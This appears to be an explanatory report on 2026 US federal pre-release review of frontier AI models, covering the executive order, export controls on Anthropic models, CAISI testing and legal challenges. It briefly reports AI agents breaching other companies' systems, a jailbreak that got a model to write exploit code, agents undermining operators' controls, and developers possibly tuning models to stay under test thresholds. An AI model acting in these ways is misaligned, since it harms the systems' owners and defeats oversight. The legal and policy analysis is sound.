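# Federal review of frontier AI models before release in the United States: legal authority, secrecy and court challenges

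## How federal review of frontier AI models took shape in 2026

In a pre-release review, people outside the company that built an AI model test it before customers can use it. The developer gives these testers early access, and they try to find out what harm the model could do, such as breaking into computer networks, and how easily a user could bypass its safeguards. US agencies were already doing this by agreement with developers before 2026. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under such agreements. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had worked with the government on pre-deployment testing for nearly two years when it published *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

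In June 2026 the federal government went further in two ways. On 2 June President Trump ordered federal agencies to design a standing, formally voluntary framework through which developers could submit their most capable models, known as frontier models, for review before release. The agencies finished the framework by August, but the White House has not made the text public. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export-control law, which governs what Americans may send abroad, to restrict two Anthropic models already on the market. The order carried a threat of criminal and civil penalties, and Anthropic took both models offline worldwide.

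### Models, access and kinds of law

A trained AI model consists of an architecture and its weights, which are a very large set of numbers learned during training. Anyone with a copy of the model can run it on their own machines and pass it on, and the developer cannot get it back. If the developer publishes the weights, the model is called an open model.

Most customers of a company like Anthropic use a closed model, which stays on computers under the developer's control. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes how the user sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer without ever seeing the weights, architecture or source code. The developer can switch off this access within hours, so the government can intervene late with a closed model in a way it can't with an open one. This kind of access also raises the question of whether a customer abroad who gets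 an answer from a model has received an export.

The statute that matters most here is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), in which Congress gave the Commerce Department power over exports of civilian technology with security uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency in charge of export controls, uses that power to issue the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). A court can strike down a regulation that goes beyond its statute.

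An executive order is a written instruction from the president to the executive branch. Agencies must follow it within the limits of the statutes, but it does not by itself oblige a private company to do anything. To do that, the president needs a power that Congress or the Constitution has already granted. So a president needs no new law to tell the National Security Agency (NSA) to offer to test AI models, but would need such a power to make a developer accept the offer.

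### Executive Order 14409

The order grew out of alarm about hacking. In April Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could detect complicated software vulnerabilities and work out how to exploit them. By Anthropic's count it had found thousands, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). The Center for American Progress (2026), a progressive advocacy group, dates the process from that announcement. Anthropic's account is consistent with this. On 30 June the company wrote that it had worked with officials on the approach behind the order for the past ten weeks, which puts the start in the second half of April. SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, reported that under an early draft the government would ask developers for access up to 90 days before release. The version Trump signed reduced this to 30 days.

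The official text, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is three pages long and mostly about defending government networks. Section 3, which covers model review, fits on one page. Trump invoked "the Constitution and the laws" but named no particular statute. He gave the agencies 60 days, which ended on 1 August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

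Section 3(a) directs the agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process to test the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The tests concern only hacking, so under the order's wording, a model that was very good at designing pathogens but mediocre at cyberattacks would not be covered. The Director of the NSA sets the threshold, but must first consult several other officials. Whether a particular model is covered then depends on whether it meets that threshold.

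Section 3(b) describes the framework. Through it a developer would be able to do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a covered frontier model;
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property;
- work with the government to select "trusted partners", the organisations that may use the model before its general release.

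The order's 30-day period runs up to the date on which the developer plans to release the model "to other trusted partners", although press reports usually describe it as the last month before release. General release comes later, and the order sets no limit on the partner stage before it. A developer following every step could therefore wait well over 30 days between giving a model to the government and selling it to the public. The order does not define a trusted partner beyond the aim of promoting "secure innovation" and better cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

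Section 3 also sets no passing standard and grants no power to delay a release. The developer hands over the model and the government examines it, but the order leaves open what happens if the government objects to what it finds.

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new AI models. This disclaimer limits only what agencies may do under section 3. Section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws and states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Ten days later, Commerce imposed a licensing requirement on two frontier models, citing export law rather than the order.

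The order uses the word "classified" only once, to describe the "benchmarking process", so the tests are secret. The threshold is probably secret too, and Axios has reported that it is classified, but the order is worded loosely enough that setting the threshold could be a separate task from running the secret tests. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not classify the framework in section 3(b) or the list of trusted partners. The nondisclosure terms in that subsection protect the developer's model while the government has it and do not make the rules of the arrangement secret, but the order does not require the government to publish the framework.

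The division of labour is hard to keep track of, partly because it involves three different Commerce Department bodies.

| Body | Role |
|---|---|
| National Security Agency (Department of War) | Its Director decides the threshold for a covered frontier model; the agency helps design the tests and the framework |
| Treasury Department | Helps design the tests and the framework; leads the software-vulnerability clearinghouse under section 2(d), which the administration launched in July as GOLD EAGLE |
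| Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (Department of Homeland Security) | Helps design the tests and the framework; advises on the threshold |
| Office of the National Cyber Director (White House) | Its Director advises on the design and the threshold |
| Assistant to the President for Science and Technology | Advises on the design and the threshold |
| National Institute of Standards and Technology (Commerce) | Advises on the design |
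| CAISI (Commerce) | Tests models by agreement with developers; the order does not name it |
| BIS (Commerce) | Administers export controls; has no role in section 3, and issued the June directive |

### The June directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. The two share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with heavy safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that block requests resembling hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 had already been through a voluntary review of sorts before Commerce stepped in. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company worked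 in the weeks before launch with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers, who together with its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards.

The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and addressed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell one company, confidentially and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for certain transactions. BIS does not have to propose a rule or invite comments first. The central demand was that Anthropic get a licence before any export of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's account, which News Times reprinted as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick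 cited an ECRA provision on emerging technology and an EAR rule on foreign military intelligence.

According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the restrictions covered sending a model out of the United States, moving it from one foreign country to another, and transferring it within a foreign country. They also covered deemed exports. Under the EAR, a company that releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as exporting it to that person's own country. The restrictions therefore applied to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States as well as to customers abroad. The requirement would last until BIS revised or withdrew it.

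The order did not bar Americans from using the models, but Anthropic complied by disabling both worldwide that night. The order took effect immediately, and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Its other models remained available.

The directive was written, although some accounts have treated it as an oral instruction, and Anthropic is not the only source for this. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Reuters saw a copy the following Monday, and Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to the Harvard Law Review. The mistake probably comes from Anthropic's first statement, in which the company complained that it had so far received only "verbal evidence" of the security problem. That phrase referred to the proof behind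 the order, not the order itself.

Lutnick said he feared that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to a Reuters report published in the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). He did not explain in the letter what had prompted it. Anthropic has since said that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get past a model's safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic, the directive came after the government learned of the researchers' report.

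Anthropic says the jailbreak was not very serious. When it gave the same tasks to other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, including its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself and has a stake in the result, but it named the models, so outsiders have a way to check the comparison. A Commerce spokesperson declined to comment to Bloomberg on the letter. The comparison addresses only part of Lutnick's concern. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, and a weakness in the classifiers matters more when they guard a model that powerful, even if the first output to get past them is minor.

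Access came back in stages. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and talks continued daily. On 18 June members of the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick with questions about what seemed to them a significant new use of export-control powers (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, this time to Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown. Anthropic would no longer need a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the entities listed in an annex, Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The exemption also covered those partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Mayer Brown places this letter one week after the directive, but the dates are two weeks apart. Anthropic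 described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure, but did not say how many there were. On the same day OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners at the government's request, Semafor reported in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

The second letter did not change Fable 5's status, so Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, returned before the model built for the public. Officials may have been thinking about who would have access, since Commerce could approve a list of names for Mythos 5, while Fable 5 was a product for anyone with an account.

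On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in another letter to Brown, which Cyber Security News quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had already agreed, possibly in exchange, to look for and address security risks in the models, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report malicious activity, according to passages of the letter that 9to5Mac reproduced. Fable 5 became available again worldwide on 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days, and the public had been without Fable 5 for 19 days.

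Anthropic said in its 30 June post that it had suspended the models for all users because it could not verify nationality, and that Fable 5 would return to users globally the next day. This rules out a story still in circulation that Fable 5 came back on 18 June with nationality checks. Tech Jack Solutions, one site that published the story, withdrew it within days in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026), after finding no restoration on Anthropic's status page. TechSpot nevertheless repeated the claim about nationality checks in its coverage of a customer's lawsuit.

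Fable 5 returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained while working with the government. It blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming work. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and thought both "extraordinarily strong", according to Anthropic's post. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give more partners access to Mythos 5, but it continued to coordinate with the government on which ones to add.

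Trump's order of 2 June asked half a dozen departments and White House offices to work out together how the government should deal with a dangerous model. While they were still drafting, the Commerce Department alone imposed the controls under its export powers. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Committee on Foreign Affairs in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

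### What is known of the framework

On Monday 3 August, a White House official confirmed that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The official would not describe its contents, say who had seen it or give a date for its first use. Asked about publication, the official did not claim that the framework was classified, but said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". By the next day, three sources had told Axios that there was no plan to publish it (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026).

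White House staff presented the framework to companies at a meeting on Tuesday 4 August. Accounts differ on how much the companies already knew. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen details before the meeting. Axios had reported the day before that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft, and in September that officials had shared a draft and industry had returned it with edits. It seems most likely that the companies had commented on a draft but had not seen the final text. It is also unclear how final the text was. Forlini (2026), writing in Fortune, described the meeting as a review of "the current draft", while Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the companies present had agreed to the arrangement.

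Nearly everything on record about the framework's contents comes from Axios, whose reporters spoke to people briefed on the meetings. According to the fullest account, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August, the framework defines a covered frontier model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".

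The framework excludes open models and includes an express statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. This exclusion is new, since the order of 2 June makes no distinction between open and closed models, and a test of hacking ability would apply equally well to both. The choice is hard to explain in terms of risk, because no one can recall an open model. A practical argument for it is that the framework's provisions for secure storage and staged access have little purpose once anybody can download the weights, though that would be a reason to review an open model before release. The reporting does not give the administration's reasons. Axios' sources said that the meeting covered open models and that staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang champions them, took part.

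According to the same Axios report, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and maintain detailed logs of who used it. Employees' access would be limited during the 30 days, though it is unclear from the report whether this means government employees, the developer's or both. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single office in charge. At the meeting, officials reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they intended to release. That would make the findings more relevant to the released model but leave the developer less time to fix serious problems.

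It is uncertain how many organisations know the terms. Axios named three companies that commented on the draft. Fortune placed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia at the meeting, along with "other leading AI companies", and the White House official spoke of talks with "many more" industry partners than the original three. The companies at the meeting left without a copy of the document. Officials did not let them scan or photograph it, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September, so the people best placed to describe the framework have been working from memory. Accounts of its exact wording therefore call for some caution, but the broad points that several sources gave independently, such as the exclusion of open models, deserve more confidence.

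By September it was also known that the final version contained no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents that their models cause before release. The omission stood out because OpenAI's agents had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. Axios' sources still did not know how a company was supposed to approach the government, who would have access to its model once it did, or which models counted. One of them said the definition amounted to the government telling developers that they would know a new frontier model when they were making one, "you know what I mean". A White House official told Axios that the administration was still working with industry on putting the framework into practice.

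## The administration's case that existing powers and consent are enough

The White House has not published a legal argument for the framework, but a respectable one can be made, starting with developers' consent. No federal law requires a company to get permission before it releases an AI model to Americans, so a developer that gives a model to government testers does so by choice, and the government needs no licensing statute to accept it.

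The largest developers have acted as if they agree. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each called the order an important step on the day Trump signed it. In *New AI Executive Order*, Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026) told the law firm Jenner & Block's clients that, with no binding commitments, companies could choose when and how to take part. The administration's argument assumes that companies are free to decline, which some lawyers doubt. An advisory on Mondaq (2026) warned that participation might become nearly mandatory in practice.

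A company that consents to review can waive its own objections, but it can't give an agency a job that Congress never gave it, and the agency still needs money that Congress has appropriated. The administration says the agencies already have what they need. When the White House (2026) launched the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse in July, it described the system as using "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government". The phrase could refer to several laws, which differ considerably in scope.

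### CAISI's testing agreements

The testing that CAISI already does has the strongest legal basis. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement laboratory. NIST's statute allows it to develop methods of measurement and testing, and to make contracts and cooperative research arrangements for that work. Testing what an AI model can do is recognisably the same kind of work. In 2021 Congress added a provision on AI, under which NIST supports technical standards and maintains a voluntary risk-management framework. Under the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986, federal laboratories can also sign cooperative research agreements in which both sides contribute staff, equipment or know-how, though the government may not pay its partner.

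The centre announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026, four weeks before Trump's order, it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest official account of the arrangement. Developers give CAISI access to models before release, and CAISI may continue testing them afterwards. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can measure what the underlying model can do and not just how well its filters work. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and they give feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified environments. By 5 May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

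This history is probably the administration's best evidence. Much of what section 3(b) of the order describes was already happening by contract under two presidents, and developers kept signing the agreements. When CAISI renegotiated the older ones to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the White House's AI Action Plan, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI withdrew.

NIST did not name the statute behind the agreements when it announced them, but none of the likely candidates would let it demand a model, delay a release or fine a company that ignored its findings. NIST claims modest benefits for the agreements, which it says support information-sharing and drive "voluntary product improvements". The framework also involves choosing which organisations get a commercial product first, which is hard to describe as measurement and so fits NIST's mission badly. If CAISI helps to pick these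 trusted partners, the government would need to cite some other legal power.

The agreements also have practical limits. They did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer, as the Congressional Research Service pointed out about the Anthropic and OpenAI versions. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had no permanent director in November, and it had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

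The centre also has a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with Trump's instruction that agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". None of this makes the agreements unlawful, but existing powers are enough to catch a dangerous model only if the centre has the staff to test it.

### What the president can direct

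Article II of the Constitution makes the president head of the executive branch and requires him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. He can therefore set priorities for agencies, make them work together and choose which official makes the final decision. Nearly everything in Executive Order 14409 is a direction of this kind.

Trump used the same power three days later in National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which the Congressional Research Service describes as a related document. He told the defence and intelligence agencies to work with industry so that national security staff could have broad access to the most advanced frontier models. He also told them to help secure data centres and AI technologies, which the Service thought could include joint testing and technical support. The memorandum suggests another justification for some pre-release testing. As a customer,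 the government needs no regulatory power to ask to examine a product before buying it or to set conditions in the contract.

This authority covers only the executive branch, and it depends on Congress for money. Section 5 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, tells agencies to carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations". The Congressional Research Service found that Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearinghouse in its budget for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October. Treasury can move staff and funds within the limits of its appropriations, but a president can't give it new funding by signing an order.

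### The NSA, the cybersecurity agency and the case for secret tests

Two security agencies supply most of the technical expertise behind the framework. President Truman created the NSA by secret memorandum in 1952, and Congress gave it statutory duties only later. The law now requires the secretary of defence to maintain, through the NSA, a unified organisation for signals intelligence, the collection of foreign communications and electronic signals. Under presidential directives, the agency's director also helps to protect national security systems, the networks that the government uses for intelligence, military command and weapons. Both jobs give the NSA a reason to want to know what a model with strong hacking skills can do, because someone could use the model against the networks the agency defends, and its own analysts might want to use it.

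Those duties don't make the NSA a regulator of American software companies, and for now it doesn't need to be one. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) observed that, because the NSA's director decides what counts as a covered frontier model, the process will probably work as a classified intelligence function rather than through public rulemaking, and that developers will have little opportunity to challenge the result. This is tolerable in a truly voluntary scheme, since the label carries no legal duty. If the label obliged a developer to submit its model or wait, the developer could ask a court whether the NSA had the authority to apply it, and why the government had skipped the public notice and comment that federal law normally requires for binding rules.

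The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has a broader civilian mission. Congress set it up in 2018 to protect civilian federal networks and to help the operators of critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, when they ask. The Binding Operational Directives that the order directs it to issue bind only civilian federal agencies. Its one notable power to compel private companies is to subpoena records that identify the owner of a vulnerable device connected with critical infrastructure, so that it can warn that owner. Because Congress specified what the agency could demand and why, it is harder to argue that the agency's statute gives it a general authority over AI.

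These agencies' legal position is strongest when they issue guidance. In October NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency issued ten practices for incidents in which an AI agent, during training or testing, acts without instruction in ways that undermine its operator's controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the recommended steps include stopping the behaviour, confirming containment before agents resume work, and notifying the government. The guidance partly fills the framework's gap on incident reporting, but companies do not have to follow it.

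The NSA's involvement is also relevant to the claim that details of cyber testing would help attackers. Officials have said little publicly to explain that claim, but the reasoning can be inferred. A test of hacking ability contains realistic attack problems and possibly unpatched flaws. Criminals could use the results to learn which models are worth stealing or jailbreaking and which safeguards have failed. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do well on them, or to stay just under the threshold, and the score would then mean very little.

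The Congressional Research Service warned that concentrating sensitive model details and cyber-threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. CAISI often receives models with their safeguards removed, which would be more useful to a thief than the versions on sale. The government therefore has good reason to keep secret where these copies are and how it guards them.

These arguments are persuasive for keeping the test problems, results and storage arrangements secret. They are much weaker as reasons to withhold the framework's ordinary terms, such as which official a developer should contact or which statute an agency is relying on. The order makes much the same distinction between the tests and the framework.

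### GOLD EAGLE and the law it leans on

The administration announced GOLD EAGLE, its clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, on 14 July. AI models can now find software flaws faster than people can fix them. If several companies scan the same widely used code, its maintainers may receive many reports of the same flaw, as well as reports of flaws that don't exist. The clearinghouse is supposed to prevent duplicate scanning, confirm that flaws are real, decide which need attention first and help distribute patches. Treasury, the cybersecurity agency and the Department of War run it in voluntary collaboration with industry, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026).

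A company that joins takes some legal risk. Its report might reveal information it promised a customer to keep confidential, or provoke a lawsuit from the maker of the faulty software. Competitors who coordinate their work may worry about antitrust law. A regulator might use a company's own report against it.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015, not the cybersecurity agency with the same initials) removes much of this risk. It covers the voluntary sharing of "cyber threat indicators and defensive measures" between companies and with federal agencies. The law protects companies that follow its terms from liability and provides safeguards on disclosure, legal privilege and regulators' use of the information, according to the law firm Hunton (2026). When companies share information with the government, the liability protection generally applies only if they use a channel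 run by the Department of Homeland Security. That is a good reason to involve the department's cybersecurity agency in a clearinghouse led by Treasury.

The Act clearly covers information about software flaws, because it defines a cyber threat indicator to include information needed to describe a security vulnerability. Its application to flaws found by an AI system is less certain. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in its lawsuit for records about the framework and GOLD EAGLE, points out that the Act doesn't specifically address AI and that commentators regard its application to AI-assisted sharing as unsettled. The definition depends on what the information describes, so it probably shouldn't matter whether a person or a model found the flaw. A bulk upload of everything a model found while scanning a network would be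 a harder case, because much of it might not be necessary to describe any vulnerability.

CISA 2015 shields the participants in a programme like GOLD EAGLE, but it doesn't authorise the programme or set up or fund a Treasury clearinghouse. Congress also specified that the Act does not permit a federal body to require a company to provide information, so the administration could not use it to make the clearinghouse compulsory. The Act doesn't help much with the pre-release framework either, because a developer that gives CAISI a whole AI model is handing over a product, not a description of a threat.

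The administration nevertheless treats the shield as essential. A senior official told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that without renewal of the Act "this effort is fundamentally challenged", a remark Protect Democracy quoted to the court. The clearinghouse could lawfully stay open without the shield, but companies' lawyers would have a much stronger reason to tell them to stop contributing.

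The Act's expiry date therefore matters, and Congress has moved it repeatedly. The Act was originally set to last ten years, and it lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). The next extension became law on 3 February and ran until 30 September 2026 (Inside Privacy, 2026).

In August the Senate passed a temporary funding bill that would also extend the Act to 11 December. The House had passed its own funding bill without the extension, but it then approved an extension to the same date, as Alger (2026) reported on 8 September in *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended*. Alger did not report a presidential signature, but a veto would have been surprising because the White House has said it wants the Act renewed for ten years. The protections therefore probably remained in force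 after 30 September, and they will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts again.

The House put a ten-year extension of the Act into its version of the annual defence policy bill. When Protect Democracy filed its motion on 1 September, the Senate's bill had no matching provision. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, had said he would not let the renewal advance without unrelated policy changes. If the Act lapses, companies keep their protection for information they shared while it was in force, but not for anything they share afterwards. Davis Wright Tremaine advised companies a year ago to prepare for a lapse.

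### The Defense Production Act

Unlike the powers described so far, the Defense Production Act does not depend on a company's cooperation. Congress passed it in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, so that the government could steer industry towards defence. Under section 705 the president may require reports from companies and inspect their records and property, for purposes that include studying whether American industry can support the national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks a fine or up to a year in prison.

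President Biden used the Act for AI in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on 30 October 2023. He told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning roughly a large general-purpose model that could pose a serious risk to national security. Until Commerce settled on its own definition, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. The figure was 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, since a smaller model of that kind might still help someone design a pathogen. The companies had to report:

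- their training activities and how they protected them against sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they kept those weights secure;
- the results of red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model do something harmful.

The 2023 order also required owners of very large computing clusters to report them. It went further than Trump's order because companies had to comply. It was milder in another way, because a company had to send the government its test results but did not have to hand over the model or wait for a reply before releasing it.

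Critics thought a law about defence production was a poor fit for AI safety, but the courts never decided the point. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. BIS had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The contrast between Biden's order and Trump's supports the present administration's case. When Biden wanted to require something of developers, he named the statute he was relying on. Trump named none in Executive Order 14409, as one would expect if he was only asking developers to take part voluntarily. He has not given up the option of compelling them, though. Wilson Sonsini took the Commerce Department's role in designing the framework as a reminder that the president can still demand information from companies about commercial technology with national security implications.

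Whether he could do so today is less certain. Section 705 belongs to the part of the Act that Congress renews for a few years at a time, and the 2018 renewal ran only to 30 September 2025. Wilson Sonsini's comment implies that a later extension was in effect in June 2026, but the section's status in December remains unconfirmed. Unless it has lapsed, the president could bring back something like the 2023 reports without going to Congress.

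Even read broadly, section 705 of the Defense Production Act only lets the government gather information. A government lawyer might stretch the right to inspect "property" to include running tests on a model, but it would be much harder to argue that the section lets the government stop a company from selling one. If the administration did base the framework on the Act, it would also lose its best argument, which is that the framework is voluntary.

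### The objection that no statute authorises the framework

Protect Democracy told the court in its motion that the executive branch had taken an extraordinary role in the release of AI models "without any apparent statutory authorization". Two lines of Supreme Court precedent support this kind of complaint, and both are stronger against an order than against an agreement.

The older one comes from the Korean War. In April 1952, with a national steel strike about to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Later courts have relied mainly on the concurring opinion of Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories:

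| What Congress has done | The president's power |
|---|---|
| Authorised the action, expressly or by implication | At its greatest; a court will usually uphold the action |
| Neither granted nor denied the power | Uncertain; Jackson called this a "zone of twilight" in which much depends on circumstances |
| Shown that it opposes the action, expressly or by implication | At its lowest; the president must rely on his own constitutional powers alone |

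If Trump had ordered every frontier developer to hand over its models for 30 days and cited only his constitutional powers, he would have been acting much like Truman in 1952, taking control of private property in the name of national security. Whether Congress had opposed him would be open to argument. Several justices in 1952 gave weight to Congress's decision not to give presidents the power to seize factories, which it had considered. On AI, the Congressional Research Service listed a bill, H.R. 6356, that would require evaluation of certain models before deployment, but a bill that Congress has not passed is weak evidence of what Congress has rejected. A court might therefore put such an order in the zone of twilight, where the president's authority to take control of a company's most valuable product would be uncertain.

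An agreement is much easier to defend than an order. CAISI's testing has some support in NIST's statutes, which would put it in the most favourable of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power in Youngstown. The selection of trusted partners probably has no such support and falls into his "zone of twilight". But the steel companies in Youngstown had a case because Truman had seized their mills, while a developer that agrees to a review gives up only what it chooses to.

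A company left off the list of trusted partners could still object that the developer had consented but it had not. It would have trouble winning, since developers are generally free to choose their early customers and no company has a legal right to be one. Its case would be stronger if it could show that officials chose the partners and the developer only went along.

Courts also apply the major questions doctrine when an agency claims sweeping power under a statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required "clear congressional authorization" before the Environmental Protection Agency could use an existing law to push power companies away from coal. The same reasoning would threaten any attempt to turn section 705 of the Defense Production Act into a licensing system, because control over which frontier models reach the market is a power of great economic and political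 importance, and Congress wrote that section to cover reports and inspections.

The major questions doctrine has little application to a voluntary framework, because the government doesn't claim a power to make anyone do anything. But courts can still use it against a programme that coerces nobody. In *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the Court relied partly on the doctrine to strike down a plan to cancel about $430 billion of student debt, even though the plan forced no borrower to do anything. The size of the plan mattered a great deal in that case, and a testing centre with a budget of $10 million is far smaller.

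A binding version might not survive a court challenge even if the government cited national security. In February 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court held that an emergency-powers statute did not allow the president to impose tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, even though the case concerned foreign trade and a declared emergency.

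No court has applied either line of authority to the framework. Unlike the framework, the June directive bound Anthropic, and Commerce had to cite a statute for it. The directive's validity depends on the wording of export law.

### The White House Accord

Trump returned to voluntary agreements in September, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other companies' systems. On 29 September he and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft has a testing agreement with CAISI, but according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed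 his 'super intelligence' accord*, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended and did not sign.

Each signatory promised to monitor its models during training and use for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, and to keep them from hacking into systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor would each check that these controls work, and a board committee would receive the reports and make sure the company fixed any problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces much of the accord's text, including the statement that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

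Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", but it is not legally enforceable. That makes it very hard to challenge in court, because Trump used no government power over the companies and they can stop complying whenever they like. Its weakness as support for the administration's case is that the company hires the auditor and none of the four layers of control is a government test. The Associated Press quoted Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology group, asking what role would be left for government testing if the largest companies set up their own evaluation systems and hired their own evaluators.

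By November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance. On 3 December it met the signatories and set deadlines, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to have its internal team and external auditor in place, and to announce a process for monitoring whether its models try to get into systems in unexpected ways. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for its controls, and it "will aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Outsiders can check at least some of this, such as whether all six companies have announced a monitoring process by the December deadline. If one has not, the government can object, but the Accord gives it no way to make the company comply.

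## The watchdogs' case that the rules must be public

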